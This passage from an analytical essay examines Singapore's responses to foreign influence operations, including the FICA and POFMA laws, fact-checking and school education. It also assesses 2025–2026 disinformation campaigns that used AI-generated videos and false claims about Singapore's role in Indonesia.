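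The government names foreign states in some cases but not others. The Ministry of Home Affairs says a diplomat from the United States, a close partner, encouraged a group of Singaporean lawyers to enter opposition politics in the 1980s, but it gives no country for the Mandarin-language campaign of 2016 and 2017. The material it published to support the FICA bill included an annex of reports identifying Iran as a foreign actor, which let it name a state by citing other people's findings. Whether the government names a state probably depends on how recent the case is and what that state could do in return.

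Jayakumar said that Western colleagues at conferences complain that Singapore "will never call out the Chinese". He replied that they do not realise what a difficult position Singapore is in, and that "everyone's doing it". His example was an American military campaign against Sinovac, the Chinese Covid-19 vaccine. According to Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), the military used fake accounts to attack Chinese vaccines and medical supplies from spring 2020 to mid-2021. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that fitted former officials' descriptions of the operation in the Philippines, many of them posing as Filipinos. In Central Asia and the Middle East, the operators told Muslims that the vaccine might contain pork gelatin and so break Islamic law. Jayakumar fears this kind of appeal to one religious group in Singapore.

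He said the campaign may have led to deaths in the Philippines. That is possible, since the country had one of the worst vaccination rates in the region and Sinovac was the main vaccine available there for about a year. But Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether they caused any deaths, and many Filipinos had distrusted vaccines since a scare over a dengue vaccine some years earlier.

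The case supports his charge of hypocrisy but does not show that silence serves Singaporeans well. Filipinos learned that a foreign military had deceived them only because journalists named it, three years after the campaign ended. Someone who hears only that "a foreign country" is spreading stories in Mandarin has little idea which stories to doubt. However, an official accusation against China could make other Singaporeans suspicious of Chinese-speaking neighbours and create some of the division the attacker wants. Jayakumar mentioned the large Chinese majority when he discussed attribution but did not spell out this risk.

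The government partly got around the problem a month after his talk. In July 2025 K. Shanmugam, by then coordinating minister for national security, named UNC3886 as a hacking group that threatened Singapore, but said it was not in the country's interest to name a state. Singapore's newspapers and broadcasters then reported that the security company Mandiant had linked the group to China, according to TechNode Global. They could do this because Mandiant had already published its finding, but there may be no such finding to report for an influence operation. By June 2026 the ministry was willing to say that posts attacking Indians in Singapore had most likely come from a platform based in China, according to The Straits Times' *Fighting disinformation and false narratives* (2026), though saying where a platform is based does not amount to accusing that country's government.

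### Platforms, schools and fact-checkers

Jayakumar was "alarmed" that American platforms were abandoning much of their content moderation, the work of finding, labelling, limiting or removing posts that break their rules. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, had said it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and rely on notes written by users. He thought it would be "disastrous" if the company did the same in Southeast Asia. The Singapore government had worked with Facebook and TikTok behind the scenes on moderation, and he wondered whether it would now issue more takedown orders or pass laws "with sharper teeth". He admitted he had not asked his contacts at Facebook or the information ministry.

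His concern is reasonable even though Singapore already has POFMA and FICA. Officials have to notice harmful material before they can issue an order against it, while a platform can look for suspicious accounts across its network. If generative AI increases the number of posts, that difference will matter more. But his own account of Facebook's conduct in 2018 is a reason not to depend on the platforms' goodwill.

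He wanted schools to teach children early what is right and wrong in using AI, in addition to the existing lessons on online safety. His example was a press report about two students at Nanyang Technological University who received a failing mark after submitting fictitious references and seemed convinced they had done nothing wrong. That case concerns cheating, and better student conduct would not stop a foreign influence operation. The Select Committee's 2018 recommendation was more relevant, as it wanted schools to teach critical thinking and the motives and techniques of people who spread disinformation.

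Jayakumar also praised fact-checking that did not depend on the platforms. He mentioned a "Sure Anot" campaign linked to the National Library Board, a public body, and a WhatsApp service that undergraduates had started as a side project. Its volunteers were independent of the government but tended to lose interest after graduating, so others had to take over. Universities were developing AI-powered checking tools with government money. Of these efforts, the volunteer service is the most likely to persuade people who distrust the state, but also the hardest to keep going.

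Experiments suggest that media education and fact-checking can work, within limits. In 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues published a test of a short set of tips for spotting false news. Reading the tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 26.5 per cent in an American sample and 17.5 per cent in a highly educated Indian one, but there was no measurable improvement in a largely rural part of northern India. In 2021 Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood reported experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain, where fact-checks reduced belief in false claims and most of the effects lasted more than two weeks.

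Researchers gave the participants in these experiments the tips or corrections to read, but outside an experiment many people never see a correction. The Select Committee noted that hardly anyone who saw the rumour that Saudi Arabia was funding Emmanuel Macron also saw its rebuttal. Elmie Nekmat, another witness, told the committee that older Malay Singaporeans found the debate about falsehoods hard to follow because the discussion and examples were all in English. Fact-checkers also have little to correct when a message consists of slanted truths or an appeal to ancestry.

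### Discussion and the limits of law

Jayakumar proposed open discussion as a response to messages of that kind. Since the war in Gaza began, he had attended many forums, often run by non-governmental organisations, at which young Singaporeans argued openly about contentious subjects, sometimes with a politician in the room. He said nobody had talked like this 20 or 25 years earlier because of "OB markers", the unwritten "out of bounds" limits on public debate. The participants might leave without agreeing, but they had met someone who seemed rational and held the opposite view. He hoped enough such meetings would rebuild the middle ground.

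The Select Committee had already recommended "safe spaces" for sensitive subjects. Jayakumar went further, saying that the hardest thing for a policymaker is sometimes "to do nothing and to let go". George Yeo, later Singapore's foreign minister, had made a similar argument in 1991, when he compared the state to a banyan tree that needed pruning so that other plants could grow. The media scholar Cherian George took up the theme in January 2025, saying that strong governance and a lively civil society were compatible, according to Mothership's *Govt needs to 'radically rethink' way it engages with social issues* (2025).

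Jayakumar gave no evidence that the forums change how people respond to propaganda. The people he described were "eager, enthusiastic, aspirational" and willing to spend an evening with their opponents, so they are probably not the people most susceptible to a hostile message in a closed chat group.

He was also answering a common criticism that whenever Singapore has a problem, the government makes a law for it. For a research project, he had charted the country's defences, including both older bodies such as the Inter-Religious Organisation and recent laws on online harms. He concluded that the government had realised "not everything can be solved with the law". This was consistent with the government's own position. Ministry of Law's *Government Accepts In-Principle Select Committee’s Recommendation For Multi-Pronged Response* (2018) records that the government accepted such a response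 in principle in September 2018, the day after the committee submitted its report. Jayakumar thought the existing laws were insufficient, and he did not call for weaker ones.

Rights groups object that the laws give ministers too much power. Phil Robertson of Human Rights Watch said in 2018 that the government had "a very biased idea" of what a falsehood was and would use the committee's proposals to censor the internet, according to Inquirer's *Singapore committee proposes new govt powers to tackle ‘fake news’*. CIVICUS Monitor made the same accusation in the title of *Fake news law proposal, another tool to crackdown on critics* (2018). According to SMU (2018), law professor Eugene Tan agreed that falsehoods were a danger but wanted judges to oversee severe powers, because a government can itself spread disinformation.

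When Parliament passed FICA in October 2021, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and other groups called for its withdrawal. They objected to its broad definitions and its limits on judicial review. Appeals against FICA orders to block or remove content go to a special tribunal, whose decision is final.

The government responds to criticism of POFMA by saying that the law does not cover opinions and that recipients of its directions can appeal to the courts. The Select Committee had argued that falsehoods damage the democratic debate that free speech is meant to protect, and that courts regularly decide what is false. Shanmugam told Parliament that a tribunal led by a Supreme Court judge would hear FICA appeals because the cases would involve sensitive intelligence.

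The committee had a fair point about the courts, but it does not answer the objection that a minister acts first, when a correction or removal matters most. Under FICA, secrecy about foreign states makes the problem worse, because if ministers block an account for being part of a foreign campaign and do not say which state is responsible, the public has to trust them on both the threat and the remedy.

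## Campaigns against Singapore and its neighbours since mid-2025

In 2026 journalists and officials uncovered several online campaigns that resemble those Jayakumar had warned about. Searches found no comment by him on any of them, and no Straits Times article by him on AI or influence operations after June 2025, though he may have commented elsewhere. The only relevant piece found was his 2026 CNA commentary on cybersecurity.

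### The Mythos commentary

Jayakumar and Foo Siang-tse, cybersecurity chief at the technology services company NCS, wrote the commentary about Mythos, a model from the American AI company Anthropic. They argued in *Anthropic's Mythos AI marks a cybersecurity moment Singapore cannot ignore* that the deeper challenge was real even if Anthropic had overstated what the model could do.

That argument is about cyberattacks and applies only partly to disinformation. Code for breaking into a computer either works or fails, so an AI model can test an attempt and try again. A propagandist gets no such clear feedback, because a view or a "like" does not show that anyone changed their mind. A model that is much better at hacking may therefore be no better at persuasion. Hacking and disinformation overlap when hackers leak stolen documents selectively or take over an account that people trust.

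In a June 2025 commentary for CNA, Jayakumar endorsed the principle "assume breach", which he took from David Koh, head of the Cyber Security Agency. It holds that organisations should expect attackers to get in and prepare to keep working. The principle can also be applied to disinformation, where it would mean expecting some false content to reach the public and preparing people for it, as Jayakumar had already proposed for schools.

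### YouTube videos about Lawrence Wong

In February 2026 CNA published an analysis of nearly 300 AI-generated YouTube videos in Chinese. Seven in ten attacked Prime Minister Lawrence Wong and spread conspiracy theories about political infighting, Malay Mail reported. More than 30 channels had posted the videos, which first appeared in late 2025. CNA considered this one of the largest and most persistent public campaigns against Singapore in recent years.

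The videos had millions of views, but experts suggested that bots or other automation could be responsible, according to the South China Morning Post. YouTube closed the channels under its rules against spam, scams and other deceptive practices. Those rules apply to spammers and states alike, so the closures do not show who ran the channels.

Benjamin Ang, who now heads Jayakumar's former research centre, concentrated on the language of the videos. In *The Trouble When Fact-Checking is In English and Social Media Isn’t*, Ang (2026) called for stronger defences in all of Singapore's languages and warned that "silos of separate linguistic realities" would let hostile actors exploit the country's diversity. Jayakumar had mostly discussed why a message might appeal to one ethnic group. Ang worried that people outside the group might not notice the message, and so would not correct it.

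### The 14 blocked posts

In early June 2026 the government ordered YouTube, Facebook and X to block 14 posts, mostly in Chinese, which suggested that Indians were overrunning Singapore. *More fake, AI content entering S’pore’s online space* (Hamzah, 2026) reported that the posts showed crowds in Little India and Indian devotees at a religious festival in Pagoda Street. The crowds were real, but the posts deceived viewers by presenting a busy district and a festival as typical of the whole country, which can be done without AI.

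Straits Times reporters examined five of the accounts, and The Star published their findings in *Anti-Indian posts on Singapore* (2026). One was a Chinese-language Facebook page called Singapore Fun House, with more than 86,000 followers. It began in November 2020 as a fan page for a Taiwanese actor, became a page about Malaysia within a year, and took its present name in June 2022. Seven of its nine managers are in Hong Kong, one is in the United States and one has not disclosed a location. The reporters found that such pages attracted followers with gossip and food reviews and mixed inflammatory posts in with them.

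Singapore Fun House and a Facebook group about Malaysia both sent readers to websites whose privacy policies named Wubianjie, a digital marketing company in the Chinese city of Qinhuangdao, as their operator. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, had said in April that Wubianjie controlled hundreds of Facebook pages that mixed views aligned with Beijing's into their content. Taiwan's National Security Bureau had made a similar accusation in 2025, though the bureau is not a neutral judge of Chinese companies.

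The other three accounts were YouTube channels, and the reporters found no single company behind them. All three had uploaded material from Chinese platforms. One mixed a Chinese comedian's sketches with what appeared to be AI-generated imitations of news broadcasts, and the Ministry of Home Affairs flagged one of these videos. Another, with 199 subscribers, republished videos from an account with more than five million followers on Douyin, China's version of TikTok. A Douyin video claiming that Indians were taking over Singapore drew more than 66,000 likes in under two weeks, but most Douyin users live in China, so the likes are weak evidence of opinion in Singapore.

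Edwin Tong, the law minister and second minister for home affairs, said on 6 June that "various foreign netizens" had probably produced the content on their own initiative. He said there was no evidence so far of a coordinated campaign by any government. Goh Pei Ming, minister of state for home affairs, told Parliament on 7 July that there was no evidence of one by any organisation either.

The links to Wubianjie do not necessarily contradict the ministers. A company that needs a constant supply of posts might repost an angry video because it is popular, without having commissioned it. Even then, the company would have spread a stranger's prejudice to its existing audience.

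A member of Parliament, Neo Kok Beng, asked Goh whether POFMA and FICA were too reactive. Goh said the government could also go "upstream", but called a discerning population the most important defence. Wong had been more concerned about the technology. On 8 June he said that AI and other tools were enabling more misinformation and disinformation (Ng, 2026, *PM Wong on population, AI-enabled disinformation*). He feared that people might no longer agree on basic facts. But AI seems to have played a small part in the 14 posts.

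AI was more prominent in a set of accounts that attacked the government for blocking the posts. The Star reported that the accounts were run by former permanent residents from China who had owned a clothing store in a Singapore shopping centre. One of them went bankrupt in 2024. The accounts posted AI-generated videos with English subtitles on Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, and one post singled out Indian political office-holders. If the reporters identified the people correctly, the case fits well with Jayakumar's claim that AI lets people without much skill or money join in. The case is small, and there is no figure for how many people watched the videos.

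### AI presenters on TikTok

In July 2026, a CNA investigation of TikTok found a much more uniform set of videos. CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026) counted about 500 videos with false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia, which had drawn more than 3 million views. According to Thairath Online's *Warning! Network Using AI-Generated Beautiful Women Spreads Fake News Targeting Multiple Countries* (2026), these made up nearly nine-tenths of the more than 550 videos that at least 30 accounts posted between October 2025 and June 2026. Almost all the videos featured women generated with AI or adapted from existing images.

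The presenters repeatedly portrayed Singapore's fortunes as dependent on China. In one invented story, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan begged China and Indonesia not to let a new shipping route bypass Singapore's port. In other videos, the makers used the fact that Singapore has been China's largest foreign investor since 2013 to argue that it had prospered by aligning itself with China and that other countries should do the same. A minister could order a correction to the shipping story under POFMA, but the argument about investment is mostly opinion. In the videos about Malaysia, the presenters blamed its allegedly slow development on policies that sidelined ethnic Chinese, an argument similar to the appeals to ancestry that Jayakumar had described.

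CNA's investigators linked the accounts because several used the same scripts, voices and artificial faces, and often posted at similar times. Each clue is weak by itself, since many people use the same stock voices and copy successful scripts, but together they make a common producer likely. They do not show who that producer was or whether anyone paid for the work. TikTok closed two accounts that CNA had sent it as samples, citing rules that cover covert influence as well as impersonation, spam and fake reviews.

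AI clearly helped the producer make one script look like the opinion of unrelated women, which would otherwise have required many willing presenters. The volume is less impressive, since some 550 videos in nine months is about two a day across the whole network, and a small team could have managed that with ordinary video equipment.

### False claims about Singapore's role in Indonesia

The October 2026 campaign concerned Indonesian politics and markets and cast Singapore as the villain. Social media posts alleged that Dino Patti Djalal, a former Indonesian deputy foreign minister, and Saiful Mujani, a political science professor, had met Singapore's ambassador at his residence on 18 October, according to CNA's *‘Clearly disinformation’* (2026). CNN Indonesia's *Dino Patti Bantah Temui Dubes Singapura* (2026) reported that Dino denied it a week later and said he would invite the ambassador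 for a meal. The embassy also rejected the claim and said it would work with Indonesia's communications ministry to address it, according to Baharudin's *Singapore embassy rejects claims of meeting with Indonesian figures, says it’s ‘disinformation’* (2026).

Other posts tied Singapore to a steep fall in Indonesia's stock market. CNA's *Coordinated disinformation campaigns target Singapore over Indonesia markets and made-up meeting* (2026) found close to 400 posts about the market or the meeting, with nearly 12 million combined views. Some accounts appeared to be working together.

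A similar story had already circulated about the rupiah. Black Dot Research's *Is Singapore the mastermind behind the weakening of the Indonesian rupiah?* traced talk of a "fiscal war" to an Indonesian plan to send commodity exports through a state-controlled channel. Singapore finances and trans-ships many of those exports, so its traders and banks could lose business, which probably made the rumour easier to believe. But on 9 June 2026 Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said in Jakarta that Singapore would continue to work with Indonesia, and the same talks produced six commercial agreements.

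It remains unclear who started the October claims or how much they relied on AI. Inventing a meeting takes only a few names, a place and a date. Coordination among some accounts could be the work of a foreign state, Indonesian political operatives or people paid to post. On 11 November, CNA's *Why Singapore is a prime target for disinformation campaigns* (2026) still described the supposed meeting as the latest case its verification team had investigated.

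Jayakumar had mostly warned about outsiders turning Singaporeans against one another, but the Indonesian claims threatened Singapore's relations with a neighbour. Singapore's laws are much less useful against such claims, because officials can have a post blocked for users in Singapore but Indonesians will still see it. The embassy therefore had to rely on a public denial and on help from the Indonesian government.

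### Whether money explains the videos

Some of the people behind these campaigns may simply have wanted to earn money. Wubianjie is a marketing company whose pages send readers to its own websites. Posts about race or a leader's downfall attract attention, so a business that depends on traffic has a reason to publish them whatever its owners believe.

In an earlier case on TikTok, Voice of America, which the American government funds, worked with the analytics firm Doublethink Lab to identify several accounts featuring AI-generated Russian women. One of the women, "Alina", supposedly lived in Singapore. Another account used the same character both to stir patriotic feeling among overseas Chinese and to make money.

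The TikTok presenters of 2026 kept to a pro-China line for nine months, perhaps because they had a political sponsor, or because a seller had found that such videos did well with Mandarin speakers. Both could be true, since a company can earn money from clicks while working for a political client. Payment records and account registrations would help to tell these explanations apart, but journalists who study the videos do not normally have them.

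### Views, attention and belief

Individual posts drew modest audiences. The 500 TikTok videos had three million views in total, an average of 6,000 each, and the Indonesian posts averaged about 30,000. Views were probably uneven, with a few popular posts and many that hardly anyone saw. The whole TikTok network had only about twice as many views as a single AI-generated video of an old man arguing with a market stallholder in Singapore, which had more than 1.5 million, according to The Star's *‘Are you single, old man?’* (2025).

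View counts also don't show whether the viewers were Singaporean. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication scholar at Nanyang Technological University, said the TikTok videos' view counts measure reach, not whether minds changed. He also thought the videos could work without convincing anyone outright, because people who repeatedly see the same claim may come to find it familiar and plausible. His explanation is reasonable, but it does not establish what effect these videos had. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the opinions of people who saw them with those of similar people who did not.

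Spotting a fake may not protect viewers either. CNA also found some 300 AI-generated videos, with more than a million views, that used the likeness of Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, to spread falsehoods about Singapore. In NUS Computing's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube*, Anthony Tung, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, said people keep watching videos they half suspect are synthetic because "detection does not equal rejection". Labelling a video as AI-generated might therefore do little to reduce its audience, though people who keep watching out of curiosity do not necessarily accept its message.

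### How Fang and the RSIS experts saw the threat

Nicholas Fang, who runs a strategic consultancy, commented on two of these cases for CNA. In *Threat of influence operations in Singapore is undefined but ever present*, Fang (2026) wrote in June that the origins and motive of the posts attacking Singaporean society were hard to discern, but that there were ways to respond. This assessment fits the evidence on the 14 posts well. He was more definite by November, when Fang (2026), in *Why information resilience matters more than ever for Singapore’s national security*, took the Indonesia claims as a sign that foreign information manipulation and interference was growing and evolving.

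He may be right, but a series of exposed campaigns is uncertain evidence of growth. CNA now has a team that looks for them, and more searching will turn up more cases even if the number of campaigns stays the same. In another commentary, *Inauthentic news sites are an evolving threat for Singapore*, Fang wrote that states favour such campaigns for their low cost and anonymity, which is close to Jayakumar's explanation. The 2026 cases are better evidence for anonymity than for low cost, since nobody has published what any of the campaigns cost.

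RSIS held its conference on disinformation on 28 and 29 October 2025, the same month the TikTok accounts began posting their videos. RSIS's *DRUMS 2025* (2026) reports that Surachanee Sriyai, a visiting fellow at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, spoke on the AI panel about how AI "shapes and warps" strategic communication. Darius Buta, the Lithuanian crisis-management official, presented strategic communication as a way to build a society's resilience.

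Fang and Jayakumar also want a more resilient public, but resilience is a vague goal. Ang was more specific when he commented on the TikTok videos in July 2026, saying that fact-checking and debunking in Mandarin lagged behind the same work in English. Singapore can close that gap without first finding out who made the videos.
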